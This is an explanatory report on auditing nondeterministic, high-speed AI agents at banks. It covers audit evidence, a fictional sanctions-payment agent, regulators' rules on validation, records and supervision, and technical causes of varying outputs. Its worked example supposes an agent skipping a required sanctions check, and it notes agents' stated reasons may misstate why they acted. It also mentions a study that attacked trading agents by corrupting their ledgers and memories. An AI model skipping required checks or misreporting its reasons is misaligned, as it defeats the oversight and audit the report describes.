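# Auditing Nondeterministic, High-Speed AI Agents for Regulatory Compliance

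## How audits of software work and what agents change

A compliance audit is an independent check on whether an organization has followed the rules that bind it. Banks and other regulated firms have had their software audited for decades, and auditors built their methods around programs that do what their code specifies. Some of these firms now also use AI agents, in which a language model (the technology behind chatbots) uses tools to carry out a series of actions, choosing each step based on the result of the last. The Omaha bank FNBO, for example, uses agents to research alerts about fraud, sanctions violations and money laundering. The bank says the agents halve the time this research takes (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*).

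Agents are hard to audit for two reasons. They are nondeterministic, so the same visible request can produce different outputs or actions on different runs. They are also fast, and an agent that works around the clock can make thousands of decisions before anyone has reviewed the first.

### What an auditor has to establish

State audit offices work from *ISSAI 400* (2019), the compliance-audit principles of their international organization, INTOSAI. Under those principles, as the Office of the Auditor General of Belize explains in *Compliance Audits*, an auditor assesses whether a subject matter complies with "authorities", the laws, rules and agreements that govern the body under audit. For a single transaction, the auditor asks what happened, under what authority, and whether it met the rule. A transaction can meet some requirements and fail others, as when a clerk sends the right amount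 to the right person without the power to approve the payment.

A conventional sanctions filter shows how auditors get those answers from software. The filter holds a payment when the recipient's name is close enough to a name on a government sanctions list. The auditor can read the matching rule in the code or the specification and compare it with the bank's policy, then test the filter with payments to invented names and check whether it holds the ones it should.

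An auditor who has tested a fully automated control, such as the filter, and found that it works may rely on it the following year without repeating the test. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US body that sets standards for audits of listed companies, calls this "benchmarking". Its standard *AS 2201* allows this only if the company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations still work and the auditor verifies that the control itself has not changed. The board also warns that unchanged code can produce wrong results from corrupted data, as when a program calculates interest from a corrupted rate table.

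An audit therefore depends heavily on how the firm controls changes. According to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), supervisors expect banks to have procedures for identifying, challenging, approving and monitoring changes, with clear roles and regular independent review.

After testing the program, the auditor re-performs a sample of the transactions, which means repeating the work independently and comparing the results. The same payment run through the same version of the filter should produce the same answer. The choice of sample matters because, under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, on audit evidence, auditors cannot project results from hand-picked items, such as suspicious or unusually large payments, onto everything else. The auditor also reconciles the bank's books with outside records, checking that payments in the ledger match the statements of the banks that received them.

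The PCAOB treats evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company as more reliable than evidence from internal sources alone, and evidence the auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence obtained second-hand. Asking staff how a control works, which auditors call inquiry, is never enough by itself to show that the control is effective. This rule matters a great deal when the answers come from a language model, because it can generate a fluent explanation for any decision.

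Banks divide risk control and checking among three lines of defense, which the Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2026) sets out for banks worldwide. The first line is the business unit, which identifies and controls the risks in its own activities. The second line is a risk function, independent of that unit, which assesses the risks itself and challenges the unit's assessment. The third line is independent assurance, usually internal audit, which reviews the work of the other two. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Statements of Position* kept internal audit in that independent role in the July 2026 update of the model.

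### The agent loop

An agent works in a cycle. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and puts the same cycle at the heart of every agent:

1. Ordinary software around the model assembles a prompt, which contains the instructions, a list of the available tools and the task.
2. The model generates a response to that prompt.
3. The response is either a final message or a request to use a tool, with the details filled in.
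4. If the model has requested a tool, the surrounding software runs it and appends the result to the prompt.
5. The software sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool request in it.

An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single task. The model only produces text, which the surrounding software turns into actions such as a database query or a payment. A firm can therefore record or refuse each request before it takes effect.

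*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the loop more formally, as a system that moves from one state to the next. In each round, the state holds the user's goal, the conversation so far, any memory and retrieved documents, the available tools, and the condition of the outside world, such as the contents of a database. The model generates an output from this state, software parses the output into an action, and the resulting observation becomes part of the next state. Because each state depends on the previous one, a small early difference can grow. The paper gives the example of a customer-support agent with tools for lookups, refunds and escalation. Given the same customer message, the agent may ask a clarifying question in one run, check the account first in another, and recommend escalation in a third. Such differences can start in the model or in the systems around it.

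An agent run's execution path is the ordered record of its tool calls, with the arguments and result of each. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) reports paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. A traditional workflow program calls a fixed sequence of services, which an auditor can examine before launch, but the paper states that for an agent "there is no single behavior to verify."

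### One payment alert

A fictional bank uses an agent to handle 20,000 payment alerts a day, around the clock. It handles one alert every 4.3 seconds on average, and 600,000 in a 30-day month. The agent can look up customers, check sanctions lists, release or hold a payment, and escalate a case to a person. The bank's policy lets the agent release a payment after a name match only if it has compared a second identifier, such as a company registration number, with the entry on the sanctions list. If it cannot make the comparison, it must escalate.

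At 2:14 one morning, the bank's filter flags a $48,000 payment from a furniture importer to a foreign supplier whose name resembles a sanctioned company's. The agent looks up the importer and finds eleven earlier payments to the same supplier. It checks the sanctions list and finds one similar name, with a different registration number from the supplier's. The agent then calls the release tool and writes a one-line reason: false match, registration numbers differ. The run takes eleven seconds and involves no staff.

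On another run, the agent might have treated the eleven earlier payments as enough reassurance and released the money without checking the list. The ledger entry, the customer's experience and quite possibly the written reason would be the same. Only the execution path would differ, and the bank would have broken its own rule. Kaptein and colleagues make the general point with a simpler example. Reading a database is harmless, but reading it and then sending an external email may be a leak, and a reviewer who looks at either step alone would not see the violation.

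A month later an auditor selects this payment for review. The auditor would want to answer the following questions, listed with the evidence required for each.

| Question about the 2:14 alert | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|
| What information did the agent have? | The alert, the customer record and the sanctions list as they stood at 2:14, which may differ from today's versions |
| What did it do, and in what order? | The execution path |
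| Which system made the decision? | The configuration: the model version, prompts, settings, tools and policies in force at the time |
| Did it have authority to release the payment? | The agent's permissions, the bank's policy on that date and any approval |
| Did a person intervene? | A record of each approval, override or escalation, with names and times |
| Did the money move as the ledger shows? | A statement from the receiving bank |
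| Would the agent decide the same way again? | A second run under the same conditions, if the bank can recreate them |

The decision record is everything the bank keeps about the decision, from inputs to outcome. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose testing whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records alone, including the inputs, the retrieved context, the tool calls, the output and any human intervention. They reviewed the research on trading agents and found no study that recorded everything the test requires. The closest captured three of the five elements they looked for. They also judged that this research serves the first two lines of defense well and the third barely at all. Their review covers published studies, and a bank's internal systems may keep more, but it suggests that few researchers have designed agents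 with auditors in mind.

### Three assumptions that agents break

The auditor would not have the same trouble with the sanctions filter as with the 2:14 alert. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to three assumptions behind the existing rules for trading algorithms, bank models and brokers' records. The first is that someone has written down the logic behind a decision, so that others can inspect it. The second is that the system's state is the firm's book, which staff reconcile daily. The third is that a validated version will treat identical inputs identically until the firm replaces it through a controlled change.

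The payment agent has written instructions, including the one about second identifiers, but instructions in a prompt work differently from code. They make some actions more likely and others less so, and as Kaptein and colleagues point out, they cannot block an action the model chooses anyway. An auditor who reads the prompt learns what the bank wanted the agent to do, but not whether the agent did it. The agent's one-line reason may also misstate why it acted. Ren and colleagues class the agent's stated reasoning as a management representation, the audit term for an assertion by the party under audit, and rank evidence from outside the agent above it.

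The assumption about state applies differently to payments than to trading. A payments team can still reconcile its ledger with other banks' statements, but an agent may also keep state in a memory that persists between sessions, and nobody reconciles that. Suppose that on Monday the agent wrongly clears a supplier and stores a note that the name is a known false match. On Wednesday it retrieves the note and releases another payment to the same supplier without checking. The books balance on both days because the error is in the agent's memory, which daily reconciliation does not cover. In *TradeTrap*, one of the studies that Ren and colleagues review, researchers altered the portfolio ledger and other components of trading agents one at a time. Small changes led to extreme concentration and large losses without triggering any risk control, and corrupted memories persisted across sessions.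 This was a deliberate attack on trading agents, so it shows what can happen to stored state but does not measure how often it happens in a bank.

Repeatability fails in two ways. First, an unchanged agent may act differently on the same inputs. *Replayable Financial Agents*, cited by Ren and colleagues, tested agents on three finance tasks and repeated each case with the same inputs, for over 4,700 reruns in all. Frontier models, the most capable available, were between 50 and 96 percent repeatable. Even at 96 percent, last year's successful test is weaker evidence about this year's decisions than it would be for the filter.

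Second, the agent may change without the bank changing anything. The PCAOB regards purchased software as especially suitable for benchmarking when the vendor gives customers no access to the source code, because changes are then unlikely. This reasoning does not hold for a language model that a bank rents, because the vendor can change the model even though the bank cannot. The configuration the bank validated may then no longer be the one handling its alerts.

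How badly each assumption fails depends on the deployment. A bank that clears the agent's memory after every alert mostly restores the assumption about state. A bank that runs its own copy of a model on its own machines controls when the model changes. It may also be able to make a single model call repeatable, since Hydari and Iqbal show that the model, its input, the random numbers and the numerical environment together fully determine the output. Written logic is harder to restore, because no setting turns the model into a rule that an auditor can read.

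### Variation and speed are separate problems

Variation and speed are separate problems for auditors, though agents often bring both. The sanctions filter is fast but deterministic. It may screen far more payments than people could check, but auditors cope because a test of one version holds for every payment of the same kind that the version handles. Suppose instead that the bank had an agent draft one credit assessment a day, and a loan officer checked each draft against its sources before anyone used it. The drafts would vary and re-performance would be awkward, but the officer would have time to find a mistake before it did any harm.

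Fixing either the agent's speed or its nondeterminism can leave the other problem unsolved. If the bank slowed the payment agent until staff could read every case, an auditor might still be unable to re-perform last month's release. If the bank made the agent perfectly repeatable, it would still decide a case every 4.3 seconds, and it would repeat its errors along with its correct decisions. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Ren et al.) reports that models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, small by current standards, were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20 to 42 percent accurate.

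The two problems are worse together. Suppose the payment agent skips the second identifier on one alert in a thousand. A tester who tries a few dozen cases before launch will probably miss this. At 20,000 alerts a day, it happens about 20 times a day, so an auditor who arrives a month later will find about 600 such cases among 600,000 alerts.

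## What regulators require firms to show

The evidence a bank needs depends on which rules apply to its agent. Regulators ask firms to show that they validated a system, kept records of what it did, and supervised and controlled it. Some of these expectations are law, and a firm that ignores them can face penalties. Others are guidance, which describes good practice but is not compulsory. Most of the texts predate AI agents, and the US guidance that a banker would naturally consult first now excludes such agents.

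### Validation

For fifteen years, US banks checked their models under SR 11-7, guidance issued in April 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The agencies defined a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, such as the probability that a borrower will default. They told banks to have people somewhat independent of the developers examine each model's design, compare its outputs with real outcomes, and monitor it throughout its use. Banks were to review each model at least once a year.

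On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, keeps the main parts of validation but sets no fixed timetable for it. It also keeps "effective challenge", critical review by experts with enough independence and standing to get a model changed. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, announced the same guidance to the banks the OCC supervises and withdrew the agency's handbook on the subject. The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on models banks use to combat money laundering.

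SR 26-2 does not bind banks. The agencies wrote that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act against legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. In a footnote, they excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The fictional bank's payment agent might have been out of scope anyway, because it releases or escalates payments and does not produce quantitative estimates. The agencies also excluded deterministic rule-based software, so a sanctions filter that follows fixed rules is out of scope too.

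Although the guidance excludes agents, the agencies expect a bank's own risk management to determine the controls for any tool it omits. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that agents remain subject to the general expectations for banks. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, accepts that the old framework suited language models badly but objects that the agencies did not replace it. The article predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank monitors, tests and challenges its agents. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, once found SR 11-7 to be a rule, although it was labeled guidance. The GAO made that finding under the Congressional Review Act, which concerns whether agencies must submit a rule to Congress, so it did not make every recommendation in SR 11-7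 enforceable. The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents.

The UK and Canada have gone the opposite way, and the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) describes international approaches as increasingly divergent. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has applied its supervisory statement SS1/23 since May 2024 to banks that have approval to calculate capital requirements with their own models. The PRA's definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, so it can cover an agent that decides whether to release a payment. Guideline E-23, from Canada's banking supervisor OSFI, names AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model. It takes effect on May 1, 2027 and also covers insurers. Both documents set supervisory expectations and are not statutes.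 A bank that runs the same agent in all three countries could therefore have to follow model guidance for it in London and Toronto but not in New York.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC filled part of the American gap on November 4, 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Its framework is a guide for OCC examiners and applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. The name comes from a recent executive order that uses "super intelligence" for what the government used to call artificial intelligence, so the bulletin is not limited to very powerful systems.

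The OCC (2026) groups sixteen components of the framework into six pillars. The last column of the table shows how each one applies to the payment agent.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | In the case of the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the bank permits the system to take | The bank's rule on second identifiers |
| Risk | What follows if an output or action is not fit for purpose | Money reaches a sanctioned company and the bank cannot recover it |
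| Control | What prevents unauthorized, inappropriate or unsafe actions | Limits on when the agent can use the release tool |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it | A named executive, and staff who watch the agent's work |
| Resilience | How the bank detects and contains failures while its business continues | A way to suspend the agent and still handle 20,000 alerts a day |
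| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls keep working | Test results, decision records and internal audit reviews |

Under the framework, a bank may classify a use of AI by its potential consequences, the "transfer of agency" (roughly, how much of the decision the bank has handed to the system) and the degree of human oversight. These matter more than technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors, including whether the bank can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data is and how broad the agent's permissions are. The payment agent would rank high on most of these factors, and much higher than the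 same language model used only to draft case notes for an analyst.

According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework lets a bank adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its validation to how nondeterministic a system is, how quickly it changes and how much it relies on models that a vendor continuously updates.

Banks may likewise set monitoring metrics and thresholds according to a system's expected variability, and may track both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. If the payment agent skipped one check in a thousand, a monthly average would put its compliance at 99.9 percent and hide the breaches.

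The framework also distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an action before it takes effect, from a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene. Banks may choose between them based on consequences, autonomy, reversibility and volume. Reversibility and volume can conflict for the payment agent, since a wrong release is hard to reverse but the number of alerts makes individual approval expensive.

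The framework does not bind banks. The OCC says it sets no supervisory expectations, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) adds that the agency does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. However, Schroeder (2026) reported for Reuters in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks typically comply closely with such guidance, so it may work much like a requirement in practice. An auditor could not properly report that a bank had violated the framework, but could use it to predict what the bank's examiner will ask.

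Examiners had been asking about AI for months before the framework appeared. By June 2026, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI in every routine examination and pressing banks on uses including lending and sanctions screening, according to a Reuters story cited by Tolomia (2026). The regulators were mainly gathering facts and had not required specific practices.

By October regulators were asking more pointed questions. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited unnamed people familiar with the discussions, who said US regulators were asking whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used agents in cyber defense, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were reportedly pressing banks to improve their recovery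 plans. These accounts cover only part of what supervisors discuss with banks, but the reported questions concern control and recovery, not whether an agent would repeat a decision.

### Records

Rules on records are older and firmer than guidance on AI. In the US, Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or themselves, to preserve specified records, including order records and business communications. They must keep most of these records for three or six years. Since a 2022 amendment, firms can either store electronic records in a form that nobody can overwrite or keep an audit trail that logs every change and deletion and allows them to re-create the original.

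Rule 17a-4 applies to types of record regardless of the technology that produces them, although it does not mention agents. If a broker's AI agent enters an order or writes to a customer, the firm must keep the record as it would for a human employee. It is less clear whether the firm must keep prompts, tool results and the model's intermediate text, which the rule does not list. A broker might keep every order and message that the rule clearly covers and still lose most of the execution path. The rule also does not apply to a bank's payment desk, so it does not cover the 2:14 alert.

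The EU's AI Act addresses a system's operation more directly, but only for uses that the law classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks, detect substantial modifications and monitor how the system works. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26 places a similar duty on the organization that uses the system. A firm that keeps logs only for this minimum period could have deleted half the year's logs before an annual audit begins. However, financial institutions must keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial-services law already requires, and that law may set a longer period.

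These duties have not started. In July 2026, the European Union adopted an amending regulation that moved the start date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. For high-risk systems that are products or safety components, the duties start on August 2, 2028. The high-risk rules apply to a system already in use before its start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities are treated separately. A bank that replaces the language model inside an old agent will have to determine whether that is a significant design change.

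The two financial uses listed in Annex III are assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The annex also covers many tools for hiring and managing staff, which a bank may use. It does not list trading or screening company payments against sanctions lists. The payment agent would therefore not be high-risk in Europe, although the OCC's approach would probably place it among the riskiest systems.

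The July amendments also affect who supervises an agent a bank has bought. If one company develops both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, the EU's AI Office generally supervises that company and can order it to retain data and explain the system. The Office's exclusive powers do not cover a bank that only uses the product, so an auditor tracing a credit decision may find that different authorities oversee the bank and its supplier.

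### Supervision and control

Brokers in the US must also supervise the work they hand to agents. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body, requires them under Rule 3110 to maintain a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warned that agents might act without human approval or beyond their intended authority, and that their multi-step reasoning could make outcomes hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider tracking agents' actions and decisions, restricting what agents can do and deciding where a person should be in the loop. For generative AI more broadly, it described keeping prompt and output logs and recording which model version a firm used and when. The report creates no new duties, but its suggestions come closer to a full decision record than Rule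 17a-4's requirements do.

Article 14 of the AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it safely. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Article 14 has the same delayed start as the logging duties.

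European trading firms already face binding rules under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) explains that MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders. An algorithm that only routes an order to an exchange does not count. An agent that chooses the price, size or timing of an order with little or no human involvement would fall within the definition, even if a language model made the choice.

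Such a firm must follow RTS 6, a detailed regulation. It must test its trading systems before deployment to show that they do not behave in an unintended manner, keep records of material changes and who approved them, and apply limits to orders before they reach the market. It must be able to cancel its outstanding orders immediately. Each year it must assess and validate its systems and write a report, which internal audit reviews if the firm has that function. RTS 6 does not specify how many times a firm should repeat a test on a system whose behavior varies, so a firm that ran each scenario once might have the required records but little assurance that the system behaves as intended.

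The February 26 briefing from ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, was meant to make supervision of algorithmic trading more consistent across the EU (ESMA, 2026). It concentrated on areas where national practice had diverged, including testing, governance and outsourcing, and touched on AI. The law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* notes that the briefing is non-binding and that firms need not formally explain departures from it. According to a summary of ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), investment firms remain fully responsible for compliance when they outsource an algorithm. On that view, a firm that rents its model from an AI company could not use the vendor's secrecy to excuse missing evidence.

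The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has chosen to apply its existing rules to AI rather than write separate ones. These rules include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and a regime that makes named senior managers accountable for parts of the business. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how these rules apply to AI. Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), proposed guidelines in November 2025 that expressly include AI agents. Under the proposal, financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI, assess how much each use matters and apply controls throughout the AI's life. MAS guidelines do not have the force of law, but MAS can consider a firm's compliance when it judges the firm's risk.

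| Text | Does it bind firms? | Does it reach agents? |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13 | No | No |
| PRA SS1/23 | As a supervisory expectation | Yes, if the agent meets the definition of a model |
| OSFI E-23 | As a supervisory expectation, from May 2027 | Yes, if the agent meets the definition of a model |
| OCC Bulletin 2026-54 | No | Yes, by name |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Yes | Yes, through the records an agent creates |
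| AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 19 | Yes, generally from December 2027 for Annex III uses | Only in high-risk uses |
| FINRA's 2026 report | No, though Rule 3110 does | Yes, by name |
| RTS 6 | Yes | Yes, if the agent sets the terms of orders |
| ESMA's briefing | No | Yes, if the agent sets the terms of orders |
| FCA's existing rules | Yes | Yes, without naming them |
| MAS's proposed guidelines | No | Yes, by name |

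### Does the law require identical outputs?

None of the binding rules in the table requires an agent to give the same output whenever it receives the same input. Regulators do require firms to reconstruct events, but a firm can do that without reproducing them. The bank needs its records from that night to reconstruct the 2:14 release, but it doesn't need to run the agent again and get the same decision, as it would to reproduce the release.

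A firm could meet the record-keeping requirements of Rule 17a-4 and RTS 6 with an agent that would trade differently if it ran again. Rule 17a-4 requires a broker to be able to re-create an original record, meaning the stored document, not the reasoning behind it. RTS 6 requires firms to have surveillance systems that can replay past orders and transactions, which means playing back market data to look for abuse.

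Other rules require firms to explain individual decisions. Under Regulation B, a US lender that refuses a credit application must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them how to obtain those reasons. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that a person subject to an automated credit assessment can ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Showing that an agent reaches the same decision every time would not satisfy either duty, because the agent could still give false reasons for it.

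Rules on conduct apply to what the firm did, whether or not it can reproduce the action. The US Treasury's sanctions office can impose civil penalties on a bank that did not know it was dealing with a sanctioned party. If the furniture importer's supplier had been on the sanctions list, the bank could not defend the release by showing that its agent reached the same answer on every rerun or that it usually got such cases right. Good controls might still reduce the penalty.

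A few texts come closer to a reproducibility requirement. Article 15 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to perform consistently in their accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system could meet this requirement while varying its wording or the order of its steps, because the requirement concerns the level of performance. The PRA goes further in SS1/23, expecting documentation detailed enough for an independent expert to replicate a model's results. The expert could expect to get the same figures from a conventional credit model, while for an agent it might be sensible to look for a similar error rate on the same test cases. However, the PRA did not write the passage with agents in mind, and a supervisor could read it more strictly. In a December 2024 paper on AI at banks, MAS listed reproducibility among the matters that banks considered during development, but it was describing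 practice and not setting a legal duty.

The OCC's framework is good evidence, at least in the US, against the strict reading that regulators expect identical outputs. It lets banks adapt their validation to nondeterminism and set thresholds for expected variability.

A firm can still create the duty for itself through its own policy. If the fictional bank promised in its policy that staff could rerun any release and get the same decision, an auditor could test the agent against that promise and report every mismatch as a breach of policy. The bank would do better to promise that it can reconstruct each decision, and to state separately how much variation it will accept when it retests the agent.

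## Why the same request can produce different actions

How much variation a bank should accept depends partly on where it comes from, because the bank can remove some kinds and can only record others. Hydari and Iqbal sort the sources into layers, and the table shows how these apply to the fictional bank's payment agent.

| Layer | What can differ between runs | Example for the 2:14 alert | What would prevent it |
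|---|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The random choice of the next piece of text | The agent calls the release tool before it checks the sanctions list | The same random numbers, with everything else unchanged |
| Model serving | Rounding in the model's arithmetic | A busier server shifts two nearly equal scores | Fixed hardware, software and grouping of requests |
| Context and memory | The text the model receives | The agent has since stored a note about the supplier | A saved copy of the whole prompt |
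| Parsing and retries | How the surrounding software handles an output or an error | A lookup times out and the software tries again | The same software, rules and timing |
| Tool responses | What the tools return | The sanctions list has a new entry | Recorded responses |

A difference in one layer can spread to the others through the agent loop, which Hydari and Iqbal write as four equations. In simplified form, *S* is the agent's state at the start of the round and *E* is the part of it that describes the outside world:

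1. *Y* ~ *P*(· | *S*): the model's output, drawn from the probabilities it assigns in that state
2. *A* = Parse(*Y*): the action
3. *O* = Environment(*A*, *E*): the tool's response, which depends on the outside world at that moment as well as on the action
4. *S′* = Update(*S*, *Y*, *A*, *O*): the state for the next round

Only the first equation contains a random draw, but the others can still give a different result on a second run. Suppose the agent's sanctions lookup times out. The surrounding software might retry it, or it might pass an empty result to the model, which could treat it as no match. The agent would then release the payment after what looked like a clean check, even though the model had done nothing random.

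### How sampling picks the next step

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and software converts the scores into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) / [exp(*z₁* / *T*) + exp(*z₂* / *T*) + …]

Here *zᵢ* is the score of token *i*, *pᵢ* is its probability, and *T* is the temperature setting. Raising the temperature shifts probability from the highest-scoring tokens to lower-scoring ones, which makes the choice vary more.

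Hydari and Iqbal work through an example with four candidate tokens that score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Suppose the payment agent has just found the importer's eleven earlier payments, and each candidate begins a different tool call. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, and a tool's name usually takes several, but the calculation is the same. At temperature 1, exp(2.5) is 12.18 and the four exponentials add up to 19.13, so the first candidate's probability is 12.18 / 19.13, or 63.7 percent.

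| Next tool call | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the sanctions list | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Release the payment | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Escalate to a person | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Hold the payment | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The software chooses an action by laying the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and drawing a random number in that range. At temperature 1, a number below 0.637 selects the list check, and one from 0.637 to 0.839 selects the release tool. A draw of 0.50 leads to the run the bank saw at 2:14, while 0.70 leads to the run in which the agent releases $48,000 without comparing a second identifier.

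The details of a tool call can change in the same way. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that retrieves active records in one run and active or pending records in another. The two queries look almost the same but can return very different data.

The random numbers come from a program that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. With a fixed seed, sampling is repeatable as long as nothing else changes. Hydari and Iqbal include code that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small, old model, on an ordinary processor and gives both the same seed, so that they generate the same text. Some commercial services let customers set a seed but may promise only a best effort to repeat an output, because the underlying systems can change.

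A seed fixes the random draw but not the boundaries between the tokens' probability ranges. Suppose the draw is 0.63695 and a rounding difference moves the first boundary from 0.6370 to 0.6369. The same seed then selects the release tool instead of the list check.

At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random. In the example, the agent would check the list every time. But when the top two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in the arithmetic can reverse their order and change which one the software picks.

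### How other customers' requests change the arithmetic

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Horace He gives an extreme example in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. In it, 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros:

- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0
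- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, the computer cannot store enough digits to keep the 0.1 next to such a large number, so rounding removes it. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. Adding the same eight numbers in shuffled orders produced 102 different totals.

A model's scores come from very long sums. A common explanation for varying outputs was that a GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, does many additions at once and combines them in whatever order they finish. Horace He found this explanation incomplete. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same answer each time, and the operations a language model normally uses to generate text do not depend on which additions finish first.

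He traced the variation to batching. To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together, and the GPU software divides up the sums differently depending on the number of requests. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. When a request is alone, the GPU may split the work between two of its processors and calculate (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). When there are four requests, the processors are busy without splitting each sum, so one of them adds *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* in order. The two methods can round differently.

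The server would give the same answers if it received the same requests in the same batches, but a customer cannot see or control what other customers send. If the payment agent uses a shared service, its 2:14 run may have been in a small batch, and an auditor's rerun at noon may be in a much larger one.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. It received 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When the lab replaced the GPU routines with ones that always add in the same order, all 1,000 responses were identical.

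The first difference in that test was harmless, since Queens is part of New York City. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, argue that firms should ask which differences affect later steps rather than whether two outputs are identical. They treat two results as equivalent if the results match on the properties that later steps use. For the payment agent, those properties might exclude the wording of the reason but would have to include the comparison of a second identifier.

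Small differences can grow. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. Outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most shared almost no tokens with the original at the same positions. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report that changing the number or version of GPUs also changes responses at temperature zero. The effect was especially strong in reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate text before answering.

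These tests compared text, so they do not measure how often rounding changes an agent's action. A tool call is short, so a mismatch within the call itself is less likely. But an agent built on a reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens before each call, and a mismatch in any of them can change its next action. There is also evidence that the effect can change results. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of hosted models by Atıl and colleagues, in which the best and worst scores available from repeated, supposedly deterministic runs differed by up to 70 percent on some tasks. The repeatability tests on financial agents are closer to the bank's case and belong with the methods for re-running a past decision.

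### What deterministic inference costs

Deterministic inference means running a model so that the same prompt and settings always produce the same output. Several methods exist, but they all require control over the server, so a bank that rents a model can use them only if the vendor offers them.

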